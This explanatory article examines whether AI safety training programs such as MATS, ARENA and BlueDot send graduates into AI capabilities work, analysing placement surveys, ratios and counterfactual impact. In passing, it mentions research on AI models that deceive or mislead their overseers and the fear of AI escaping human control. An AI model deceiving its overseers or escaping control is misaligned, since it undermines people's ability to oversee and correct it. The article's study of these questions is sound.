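# AI safety training programs whose graduates join capabilities teams, and the debate over their net impact

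## What is the complaint about AI safety training programs?

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and research fellowships that prepare people for careers in preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Their organizers worry most about catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Nonprofits run many of the programs with philanthropic money, and some AI companies now run their own. People in the field call this work field-building or capacity building. The complaint is that the training also equips people to build AI, some graduates go on to do so, and the programs may therefore speed up the technology whose dangers they are meant to reduce.

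80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The guide also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety training programs, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That would be comparable to the entire full-time workforce in 2025, though the estimate may count some people twice, since one program often leads to another.

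### What the programs teach

An introductory course presents the arguments for worrying about AI and outlines who is working on the problem and how. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people with its AI safety courses. Such a course probably does little on its own to improve anyone's engineering skills.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp that brings around 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks and pays for their travel, housing and food. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) ARENA's autumn 2026 curriculum opens with an optional week on PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and backpropagation, the calculation through which a network learns from its errors. Participants then build and train their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and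 practise interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The next week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It goes from the basics up to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward, and GRPO, an algorithm developers use to train models to reason. Participants then learn to write tests for models and build AI agents, and they finish with a week-long research project.

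A mentored fellowship is closer to a short research apprenticeship. MATS, the fellowship that figures most in this debate, began in late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 cohort will run for 12 weeks, with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Some mentors come from independent groups such as Redwood Research, and others come from the frontier labs Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of support, and over 80% of those who apply get it.

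Frontier labs have begun to offer similar programs themselves. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April for outside researchers who want to work on safety. Anthropic's program is older. An earlier Anthropic posting described a safety program and a security program, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the fellowship has since stopped focusing exclusively on safety. Anthropic now lists five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. The general qualifications for all five are wanting AI to be safe and beneficial, being interested in a full-time job at the company, and having a strong background in computer science, mathematics or physics. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office, adds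 that the main technical requirement is strong Python programming and that applicants don't need a PhD or earlier machine learning experience.

The overlap exists because safety and capabilities work require the same skills. A researcher studying how a model comes to mislead its trainers and an engineer trying to make the next model write better code both need to be able to train a model, work out why a run failed, and run it again at a larger scale. The labs pay well for these skills. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, compared with $6,400 at MATS, which also covers board and lodging. Anthropic also offers established technical leaders short residencies at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI companies can pay some employees millions and that safety organizations cannot match that pay.

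### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work aims mainly to prevent harm from AI systems, whether the employer is a lab, a nonprofit, a university or a government. For example, someone at the nonprofit Apollo Research who designs tests for whether a model deceives its overseers does safety work. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely sold. It includes pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text), reinforcement learning for performance, training infrastructure, product engineering, and making a lab's training runs faster and cheaper.

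One definition looks at the aim of the work and the other at its effect, so a job can meet both. Improving RLHF makes a model more likely to do what people want and to decline harmful requests, which sounds like safety work. But Rogero's *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises engineers against joining any frontier lab, calls RLHF a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots, which seems right. Security research can also meet both definitions. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes projects in which fellows' AI agents reportedly found millions of dollars' worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts. Defenders can fix the flaws such an agent finds, but the agent is also a more capable attacker than earlier ones.

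### Why faster progress may count as a harm

The complaint is persuasive only to someone who thinks faster AI progress is bad. People who think so argue roughly that AI systems that outperform people at most tasks may arrive fairly soon, that nobody has a reliable method for making them do what their makers intend, and that a system pursuing other ends could do irreversible damage. Finding a method takes time, and so does writing laws. On this view, work that speeds up the systems more than it speeds up the method leaves less time for both, so an extra engineer at a frontier lab can do harm without building anything dangerous in itself. Rogero holds an unqualified form of this view, that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems and that until one does, frontier research hastens human extinction.

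Some people reject the premise that AI is dangerous. Commenting on Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026), Jamie Harris suggested that AI might be very beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work delays the benefits and draws money and talent away from better uses. Schmied replied that such delays do not matter from a longtermist perspective, which gives most weight to the very long-run future, but this will satisfy only people who share that perspective.

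Others accept the danger but doubt that training programs speed up AI much. One is Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) writes that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that the programs' future contribution to its pace must be small. Bergal also thinks that a world without the safety movement would have gained little time and would face the risks "more blindly". Bergal presents these views as intuitions.

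### The complaint at its strongest

In 2023 MATS wrote that people were criticizing programs like its own for training more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, encouraging talent that "ends up furthering capabilities", and diluting the field's thinking with newcomers who were naive or too quick to defer to others. MATS called these real and important concerns and replied to each. The debate over net impact is about the capabilities criticism, but the other two contribute to it. If safety organizations cannot hire everyone who trains for them, the rest will look for work where their skills are in demand. 80,000 Hours says that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer is looking for. A newcomer who took the case for caution on trust may also give it up more easily when a lab offers them a job.

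A critic could argue that safety training programs supply AI labs with engineers at the expense of donors who fear what those engineers will build. The donors pay to find unusually able people, including some whom the labs' own recruiters would have missed. The programs teach them to train models and introduce them to lab employees, but nothing binds graduates to a career in safety, and the labs can outbid every other employer. The critic could also cite a precedent, since Schmied notes that safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal argues for funding the programs because they reliably change what people do with their careers. If that is true, the critic could reply, the programs bear some responsibility for the careers that turn out badly.

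The precedent is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Bergal's post counted the three labs among the movement's harms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and often criticizes these programs, replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the movement's long public record of taking the problem seriously before it was fashionable. He still thought it "pretty plausible" that the net effect is strongly negative.

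The debate involves four overlapping groups. Program organizers, such as the staff of MATS and ARENA, maintain that they add far more to safety than to capabilities. Funders decide which programs grow. The main ones are Coefficient Giving, whose capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and projects. Critics write mostly on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). They range from people who want stricter admissions to people who, like Rogero, want nobody to join a frontier lab. Lab staff mentor the fellows and hire many of the graduates, and some argue that safety research inside the labs is among the most useful there is.

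### Three versions of the complaint

Critics do not all mean the same thing, and evidence that answers one of them can leave another untouched.

The simplest version of the complaint is that graduates take capabilities jobs. Someone might learn reinforcement learning at a bootcamp, spend a few months on a safety project, and then join a team that trains a commercial model to perform better. Job titles offer a rough check on this. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Lab-run programs make the complaint harder to assess, because a person may now enter a fellowship with a safety reputation and go straight into its reinforcement learning or systems track. Business Today's headline calls Anthropic's entire five-track program a safety fellowship.

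Rogero's version concerns graduates who take safety jobs that help the lab anyway. In his view, most of the safety work that labs do either enables them to keep building larger models or excuses them for doing so, and he tells prospective safety researchers to worry about this rather than about being forced onto capabilities projects. A technique such as RLHF goes into the next product, a test for dangerous abilities can become a target for improving the model, and a better understanding of a network's insides may suggest ways to make it more efficient. Safety work excuses labs by helping their reputation. Geoffrey Miller, in a comment on Schmied's list, accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting "naive young EAs" for safety work that amounts to little more than corporate virtue-signaling. Someone who believes this would not be reassured by a high share of alumni in safety jobs if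 those jobs are at labs. Rogero does credit the labs with valuable research, including much of the world's interpretability work. His list of better employers for people with machine learning skills includes METR and Apollo Research, where ARENA says some of its alumni work. His complaint would mostly not apply to a program that sent its graduates only to places like those.

Another version of the complaint is that the programs' culture makes joining a lab the normal next step. Lab employees mentor the fellows, and the labs' own fellowships ask for people who would like to stay on. Public guides also group safety research with other frontier AI work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), for example, gives newcomers a single list of ways into "frontier AI and AI safety research". Bergal collected career stories to show that field-building works, and a few of them show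 how the path comes to feel natural. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, recalls that an internship there gave him a sense that "this is a career path", and he later accepted an offer from Anthropic. Gabriel Wu directed a student AI safety group at Harvard, applied to labs, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him. Both went into safety research, so neither story is evidence of harm, but the same kinds of friends, workshops and introductions would lead someone with weaker convictions to a lab just as easily.

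This version of the complaint is the hardest to test, because a program could place nobody in a capabilities job and still help make the labs the place where ambitious people want to be. Habryka's rough rule for telling good capacity building from bad fits it best. He asks whether a program mostly moves people into positions where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where the main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is going on. A program can do badly by that rule before any of its graduates works on a commercial model.

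## Where do graduates of these programs work?

Placement data can test the simplest version of the complaint, that graduates take capabilities jobs, but few are available. MATS has published the most, and its evidence is one survey, a percentage in its recruiting posts, and a ratio in a forum comment. The headline figures from ARENA and BlueDot Impact count graduates who go into safety work and omit those who take capabilities jobs.

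### What MATS has published

In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The 72 people who responded were 46% of the total, which implies about 157 alumni. About 35 respondents (49%) described their current work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control", about 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". The remaining 15 or so did other things, presumably including the alumnus who reported a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment.

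MATS originally reported that five alumni, or 7%, worked on capabilities. It later removed two who had finished the program too late to belong in the sample and two who had first answered in September 2024, after the cut-off for the statistics. That left 1 of 72, or 1.4%. Restoring the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS objects that this would misrepresent the alumni, because several others also answered late and would still be left out. The objection is fair, but a rate that two people's answers can triple is weak evidence of how many alumni work on capabilities.

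MATS published the job descriptions of all three alumni who had chosen capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which is capabilities work under almost any definition. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is harder to classify. The third was helping "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator for defensive technologies, which few critics would worry about.

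In a January 2026 recruiting post for its summer program, MATS (2026) wrote that approximately 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and that around 10% had co-founded safety organizations or research teams. The post mentions over 500 researchers supported since late 2021, but an earlier post for the same program pairs the same 80% with 446 fellows, so MATS may have meant about 360 people or about 400. Neither post includes a response rate, a date for the count, a definition of "directly", or a figure for alumni working on capabilities. MATS also reports 75% for alumni who graduated before 2026, and the difference could come from a different cut-off, a different definition or people changing jobs.

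In March 2026, commenters on Bergal's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* compared how many MATS alumni work in capabilities and in safety. One reader worried that training programs create a pipeline into capabilities work. Another replied that, according to the 2024 survey and excluding independent researchers, MATS sent 3 people into capabilities for every 100 it sent into safety. A further reply, evidently from someone at MATS because it referred to "our alumni", cited "longitudinal MATS career data" in which the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs was 8:1. That is 12.5 alumni in capabilities jobs for every 100 in safety jobs, about four times the earlier estimate.

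Several things could explain the difference. MATS had told a reader of the 2024 report that the survey data were incomplete and that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since the information was usually public. The new ratio may include people who ignored the survey. Some alumni may also have moved into capabilities after 2024, or the later, larger cohorts may have gone there more often. The comment gives no counts, dates or definitions for the ratio, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. The new ratio is still more credible than the survey's, because it appears to rest on more than voluntary answers and an organizer has little reason to exaggerate how many of its own graduates work on capabilities.

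### An illustration with 500 alumni

If 80% of MATS alumni work in safety or security, and there is one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, then out of 500 alumni, roughly 400 would work in safety or security and 50 (10%) in capabilities. The other 50 would be elsewhere, for example in academic research outside AI safety, at ordinary software companies or between jobs.

These numbers only illustrate the scale, because the 80% and the 8:1 ratio may rest on different samples and are worded differently. MATS's percentage covers alumni who "work directly" in the field, while the ratio covers people in "roles". A doctoral student with a safety thesis or an independent researcher living on a grant might count toward the 80% but not the ratio. If 100 of the 400 were such people, the ratio would apply only to the other 300 and imply about 38 people in capabilities. Starting from 75% instead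 of 80% would give 375 people in safety, 47 in capabilities and 78 elsewhere.

On any of these assumptions, 38 to 50 of the 500 went into capabilities and several times as many went into safety. The published figures do not support the worst fear, that most graduates of a program like MATS end up building more powerful models. But that is still far more people in capabilities than the single 2024 respondent would imply, and that many skilled researchers could staff a serious team at a frontier lab. Whether eight safety hires to one capabilities hire is a good ratio depends on how many safety hires it takes to offset one capabilities hire, which placement data does not measure.

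### Other programs

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of the course, when few of them have had time to change jobs. All 26 people who finished the bootcamp that ended in June 2026 responded, and none reported heading for a capabilities team. Six had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety or alignment, all secured before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, eight were applying for alignment jobs, five planned to apply, and one intended to work where AI safety meets biosecurity.

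The result offers limited reassurance because participants were telling ARENA their plans just after spending five weeks, at its expense, in an office full of safety organizations. Only six of the 26 had jobs, and ARENA can claim little credit for those. Earlier reports follow the same pattern. After the autumn 2024 course, ARENA counted four people in full-time safety jobs and 24 of 33 who were applying or planned to. After the next course, it counted eight with confirmed offers, mostly to be research scientists or doctoral students, but most of the eight already had those offers when the course began. After its sixth course, it reported four with offers and 23 applying or planning to apply. ARENA would learn more by asking the same people again two years later.

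BlueDot Impact examined 342 people who took its alignment course in 2022 and concluded that 123 of them, or 37%, now work roughly full time on AI safety, compared with 18 when they started. That share is high for an introductory course, but it doesn't show how many of the other 219 train commercial models, which a critic would want to know. The 219 could also include software engineers who never changed jobs, students and civil servants.

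The available numbers on Redwood Research's two bootcamps, a machine learning course called MLAB and an interpretability course called REMIX, measure their influence on people's careers, not where graduates went to work. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name the four things that had most influenced their careers. Seven named MLAB or REMIX, and six named MATS, under its earlier name. Coefficient Giving had sought out people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The sample would therefore have included few people who took MLAB and then joined an ordinary product team, so the answers cannot show how many did.

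The broadest count comes from an independent researcher who reviewed more than 600 profiles of alumni and current participants at nine fellowships. The profiles included 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI (which trains people in AI governance), and 67 from the Pivotal fellowship. In reply to a reader, the researcher estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, had gone to frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. The researcher used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of safety work, and asked readers to treat the results as directional rather than precise.

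The estimate is a rough check on MATS's ratio. If the 30 were spread evenly, about ten would be MATS alumni, or under 5% of those in the sample. But several of the nine fellowships prepare people for policy or journalism, and their graduates are unlikely to join a pretraining team, so MATS, with its technical fellows, may account for more. If it had produced 22 of the 30, they would be 10% of its alumni in the sample, the same share as in the illustration. The estimate is therefore compatible with 8:1 but doesn't confirm it. It also measures something slightly different, because it may count lab employees who work in law or communications and it leaves out capabilities engineers at smaller AI companies.

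The same researcher found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen had links to both MATS and SPAR, a part-time program that pairs newcomers with research mentors, and seven to both MATS and ARENA. Adding up the programs' success figures therefore counts some people twice. Someone who went from ARENA to MATS to a job at Apollo Research counts as a success for both programs. If that person later joins a capabilities team, both programs have a graduate there, although the field has lost only one person.

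Labs that run their own fellowships can answer the question more easily because they know which teams their fellows join once hired. They could publish the split between safety, reinforcement learning and systems work without surveying anybody.

### How missing answers could change the ratio

Alumni who answer a program's survey may differ from those who ignore it. Those who have joined a pretraining team may not want to tell the people who trained them to prevent harm from AI, and those who have left the field may not bother to open the email. Alumni who have safety jobs and remember the program fondly have more reason to respond. People with demanding safety jobs also ignore surveys, so the direction of the error is uncertain, but the results are more likely to overstate than understate the share of graduates who work in safety.

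MATS's 2024 survey shows how large the error from missing replies could be. About 85 of the 157 alumni did not answer. Of the 72 who did, about 56 were in safety, counting independent researchers, and one was in capabilities. The table keeps those answers fixed and changes only the assumption about the rest.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Safety, all alumni | Capabilities, all alumni | Ratio |
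|---|---|---|---|
| Same jobs as those who answered | 122 | 2 | about 60:1 |
| 60% in safety, 10% in capabilities | 107 | 10 | about 11:1 |
| 50% in safety, 20% in capabilities | 99 | 18 | about 5.5:1 |

The last row assumes that half of the non-respondents work in safety, yet its ratio of safety to capabilities workers is about a tenth of the ratio among respondents. The survey found only one capabilities worker, so a handful more among the non-respondents would greatly lower the ratio. The safety total varies much less, from 99 to 122 across the table, so the claim that most alumni work in safety is much more reliable than any particular ratio.

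The 8:1 ratio that MATS gave in 2026 lies between the last two rows, as one would expect if capabilities workers had been less likely to answer in 2024. But later job changes and later cohorts could also have produced that ratio, so the match is only suggestive.

### Job titles and self-description

Looking graduates up online avoids the problem of unanswered surveys, but job titles can be ambiguous because frontier labs give many technical employees the same one. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus reported plans to join Anthropic as a Member of Technical Staff and work on Evan Hubinger's team, which studies models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone reading only the title could not tell that this was a safety job and might count it as capabilities. They might also count a pretraining engineer with the same title as safety because the engineer's profile lists a MATS fellowship.

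Survey respondents can explain what they do, but they also categorize their own work. The alumnus at the start-up incubator chose capabilities, although MATS lists several start-ups founded by its alumni, such as Leap Labs and Workshop Labs, among its AI safety successes. The alumnus doing both alignment and pretraining also chose capabilities, but a more defensive person with the same job could have chosen alignment. When only a few people are in the capabilities category, choices like these determine the ratio.

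The category "AI safety/security" has the opposite problem of being too broad. It can include a researcher at a nonprofit, a founder selling a testing product, and an engineer who protects a lab's models from theft, and MATS gives one percentage for all of them.

The alignment category in MATS's 2024 report combines safety work inside frontier labs with safety work elsewhere. A reader of the report asked what share of alumni held any role at a lab. MATS replied that safety staff at the labs had generally chosen the alignment category, that some had also chosen capabilities, and that it would share better data separately. Other alumni clearly work outside the labs. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, wrote on LessWrong that several were at UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*). MATS has not said how many alumni are in each group.

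Some critics care more about that division than about the 8:1 ratio. Suppose 150 of the 400 alumni in the illustration do safety work at frontier labs. A critic who thinks such jobs do neither good nor harm would leave them out and count 250 people in safety against 50 in capabilities, or 5:1. Rogero, who thinks most of them help the labs build larger models, might count them as capabilities workers, which would make it 250 against 200. The number 150 is invented, and without the true number nobody can say which of these ratios MATS has achieved. Much of the disagreement is about whether lab safety jobs should count as safety work at all.

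### Careers that keep moving

Every figure so far describes alumni at a single point in time. The most recent alumni in the 2024 survey had left MATS less than a year earlier, and many were still looking for a position. Since MATS, over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. The 29% doing independent research were the least settled. One alumnus had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Someone in that situation counts as a safety researcher in the survey but may be working elsewhere a year later.

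Small flows between safety and capabilities work can also change the ratio substantially. If 20 of the 400 people doing safety work in the illustration moved to capabilities, the ratio would fall from 8:1 to about 5.4:1 (380 to 70). If 20 of the 50 in capabilities moved to safety instead, it would rise to 14:1 (420 to 30). The word "longitudinal" in the March 2026 comment suggests that MATS has followed the same people over time and could say which flow is larger. That would be more informative than the ratio, because the labs' pay and reputation influence people for many years after a 12-week program ends.

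A program's placement figures can also look better depending on when it counts its alumni. About three quarters of MATS fellows go on to the funded extension, where they do safety work that MATS has arranged. Including them would raise the share of alumni working on safety without showing that anyone else wanted to hire them, and MATS does not explain in its posts whether it leaves them out.

Public career stories don't fill the gap, because they come mostly from people who went into safety. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to attend MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without the program. Adam Kaufman did his MATS fellowship at Redwood Research, took time off from college to stay and still works there. Max Nadeau taught at Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship there, and now makes safety grants at Coefficient Giving. Bergal, who collected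 these accounts, says they are to some extent cherry-picked. The MATS alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team have contributed only a few anonymous words to a survey. Learning how they got there, and whether they think of it as leaving safety work, would help this debate more than another success story.

### The data MATS still wants

In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement dated September 7, MATS's staff call their assessment of their own impact "more qualitative than it should be", even though MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year toward AI safety research. The new analyst will decide which career outcomes to collect and how often, check the data that MATS gathers automatically or that fellows report themselves, and combine historical records from separate systems. Informed evaluators will review some of the results.

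The advertisement appeared about six months after the comment that gave the 8:1 ratio, so the ratio probably comes from records that MATS still wanted to clean and check. The job starts no later than December 1, so better figures are unlikely before 2027. MATS also wants the analyst to judge fellows by their "counterfactual, marginal impact". Even a perfect list of where 500 people work would not be enough to measure this, because it depends on what they would have done if MATS had turned them down.

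## Would they have gone into AI without the program?

A program may have had little to do with the job a graduate takes, so measuring its effect requires comparing the graduate's career with the one they would have had without the program, which evaluators call the counterfactual. If an engineer would have joined a pretraining team anyway, that job shouldn't count against the program, just as a safety job shouldn't count in its favor if the researcher would have found one anyway.

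In the earlier example, 400 of 500 MATS alumni work in safety and 50 in capabilities. If 350 of the 500 would have gone into safety and 30 into capabilities without MATS, the program added 50 people to safety and 20 to capabilities, a ratio of 2.5:1 instead of 8:1. But if only 200 would have gone into safety and 100 into capabilities, MATS added 200 people to safety and kept 50 out of capabilities, and the complaint would be wrong even though 50 alumni build more powerful models. Both sets of numbers are hypothetical, and either would fit the placement figures MATS has published.

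### MATS's case that its scholars were heading into AI anyway

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS said it believed that most of its scholars "would have ended up working in AI/ML regardless". Its reasons were that the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, only 10% of scholars were undergraduates, and mentors mostly picked technically strong people who were already involved in AI. On this account, the program mainly redirects toward safety people who would have worked on AI anyway, and most of those who end up in capabilities are people it failed to redirect.

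Many MATS scholars seem qualified enough to have found technical work without the program. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, report that 28% of that winter's 63 scholars had a doctorate or were working on one, and another 30% had or were finishing a master's degree. About 40% of the scholars got a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Applicants have not become noticeably less qualified since then. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth programs, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, although the commentary on those figures describes the opposite trend. The categories also leave out about a quarter of the applicants to the tenth program, so the latest year is hard to interpret.

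At the start of the winter program, MATS also asked its scholars what they would most likely be doing without it. About 24% chose alignment research on their own, 13% alignment research with a mentor, 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% classes. Scholars could pick more than one answer, so up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, and MATS can claim less credit for them. The 21% who chose industry jobs fit MATS's argument well. One scholar said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but that this might not have been realistic. The answers cover only that winter, so they are weak evidence of where the same people would be working three years later.

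Some alumni were keen enough that they might have found another way into the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% told MATS they would have come without a stipend. That may partly reflect their finances, since some alumni who said in an earlier survey that they would have accepted a low stipend had savings or a job to return to.

The weak point in MATS's argument is the phrase "AI/ML", which covers many jobs. In the same reply, MATS dismissed most of what typical capabilities researchers do as "pointless stuff like image generation". A scholar who would otherwise have done that kind of work but instead joins a frontier lab's pretraining team would have worked in AI either way, but has still made the change critics fear. MATS therefore answers the complaint only if its scholars would otherwise have worked on something equally consequential.

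MATS could plausibly cause a change like that. It surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. All of these help with applications to a lab's capabilities team as well as its safety team. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, but the alumni who didn't reply may include some it helped get capabilities jobs.

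A program can also change when someone enters the field. MATS wrote in 2023 that, by speeding researchers up, it probably did more good than their immediate jobs would suggest. The 2024 survey offers some support: 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. A program could speed up capabilities careers too. If 50 people join labs' capabilities teams a year early, the labs gain 50 person-years of skilled work, even if all 50 would have joined eventually. Anyone who expects the next few years to decide how AI turns out would consider that a significant harm.

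### Bootcamps, courses and student groups

The argument that graduates would have gone into AI anyway gets weaker as programs recruit people further from machine learning. ARENA offers an optional first week on PyTorch and backpropagation because some participants need it. A physicist who arrives without those skills and leaves able to train a model with reinforcement learning can pursue a career they weren't ready for five weeks earlier. If that physicist later takes a job at a frontier lab, ARENA probably deserves more of the credit or blame than MATS does for a machine learning doctoral student who makes the same move.

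Some people who go into AI safety were headed for other careers. As an undergraduate, Neel Nanda was "pretty sure" he would go into finance, and he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. On a call, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too much of a perfectionist about AI safety and put him in touch with people working on it, and he took a year of internships instead. It is hard to argue that Nanda would have worked in AI anyway. His advisers can claim a success because he went into safety research, but they would have deserved most of the blame if he had gone into capabilities.

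Even some MATS scholars did not fit the program's description of them. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably would not have gone into technical research without the program, and put the chance that this was a good thing below 70%. Another thought that staying in a machine learning engineering job would have made them a better engineer, because the technical problems there were harder. MATS may therefore have slowed that person's development of skills that capabilities teams want.

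BlueDot Impact's figures show that far more graduates can enter a field than enter it because of a program. Among the 342 people who took its 2022 alignment course, 105 more now work on AI safety than did at the start. But according to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page on such programs, only 20 work on AI safety because of the course, which is about a fifth of the increase, however BlueDot arrived at that number. Presumably most of the others signed up because they already wanted to change careers. The same reasoning should apply to any of the 342 who went on to build commercial models, and an introductory course that teaches little engineering may have caused even fewer of those moves. It could still have caused some by convincing people that AI was the most important thing they could work on.

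### What people in the field credit

The broadest evidence on influence is the 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, in which 329 people named their four main career influences without a list to choose from. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that some 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx (12%). Almost as many (11%) named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of AI. Only 2% named MATS, but that is weak evidence about the program because the answers mostly reflect 2020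 to 2022, when it was just starting.

Bergal cautions that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves, and that respondents knew the funder was asking and may have had the projects it funds in mind. Coefficient Giving tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. Bergal also advises against treating the 2023 results as a guide to what influences people now. A similar 2020 survey had much the same sampling problem, because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, sent most invitations to people it or its advisers knew.

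The survey probably also missed most people who went into capabilities work. If a student group steered 60 people into safety and 40 into capabilities, a survey that reached only the 60 would make it look just as good as a group that steered 60 into safety and nobody into capabilities. The survey is reasonable evidence that student groups and career advice change what people do, but it can't show whether the changes are good on balance.

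People may also name something as an influence even if they would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that her friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier. Both could fairly list these among their top four influences, but they describe an effect mostly on timing. Adam Kaufman gave his student group more credit, and imagined that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

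### Do the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count?

The broadest claim about attribution is that earlier capacity building is responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter who raised it on Bergal's post thought that if you count the three labs, capacity building has probably been strongly harmful so far, but added that it is "not clear that you should" count them.

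The claim holds only if the movement made the labs' founding more likely and the labs sped up AI progress. The first is plausible, since worry about dangerous AI was among the founders' stated reasons for starting OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is harder to judge. Large technology companies were already investing in AI, and well-known researchers could have raised money from investors who had never heard of the safety movement. Without these labs, others might have trained similar models somewhat later, and the size of the harm depends on how much later, which nobody knows. Bergal doubts it would have been much later, but someone who accepts every other premise but thinks the labs brought powerful AI forward by five years could reach the opposite conclusion.

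Habryka replies that the benefits must then be counted just as broadly, which rules out counting only the harms. He points to the movement's public record and its role as one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI, and he thinks these two benefits together may outweigh the harm from acceleration. Bergal finds the reply largely convincing, but it doesn't show that the net effect is positive, and Habryka is far from sure that it is.

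His main objection is to treating capacity building as one thing. He argues that some of it undermines what other efforts have achieved, so some programs are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad. Bergal is more optimistic but also recommends judging particular projects by their effects on particular groups of people. By that standard, the founding of the labs is mostly irrelevant to MATS, since all three existed before its first cohort arrived. At most, it shows that a safety movement can lead to the creation of such labs. MATS alumni have founded organizations of their own, and a critic could reasonably worry that one of those will some day become a frontier lab.

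### Following the people who just missed

Better evidence could come from comparing the applicants a program only just accepted with those it only just rejected, by looking up where both groups work two and five years later. The groups should have been similar when they applied, so the program would have caused most of any lasting difference between them. If 10% of each group worked in capabilities, the program would probably have caused few of those careers. If 10% of the fellows but only 4% of the rejected applicants did, that would support the critics. Someone who didn't know which applicants had been fellows should sort the jobs into safety and capabilities, using definitions fixed in advance. Economists have compared applicants on college waiting lists in a similar way to estimate how an elite education affects later earnings.

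MATS could compare its scholars with suitable applicants it did not admit. In the winter of 2023–24 it could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, and Rocket and colleagues describe the people who narrowly missed a place as generally quite talented. For the summer of 2026, mentors ranked 188 of about 2,200 applicants and MATS made about 120 offers, so nearly 70 ranked applicants did not get one.

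One cohort would be too small for a reliable comparison. If 10% of 120 fellows and 5% of 70 applicants who narrowly missed admission went into capabilities, that would be 12 people against three or four. The gap would be about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone produces gaps that size fairly often. If five cohorts of this size showed the same rates, the gap would be about three times its standard error, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. Smaller programs such as ARENA would need to pool their data with others.

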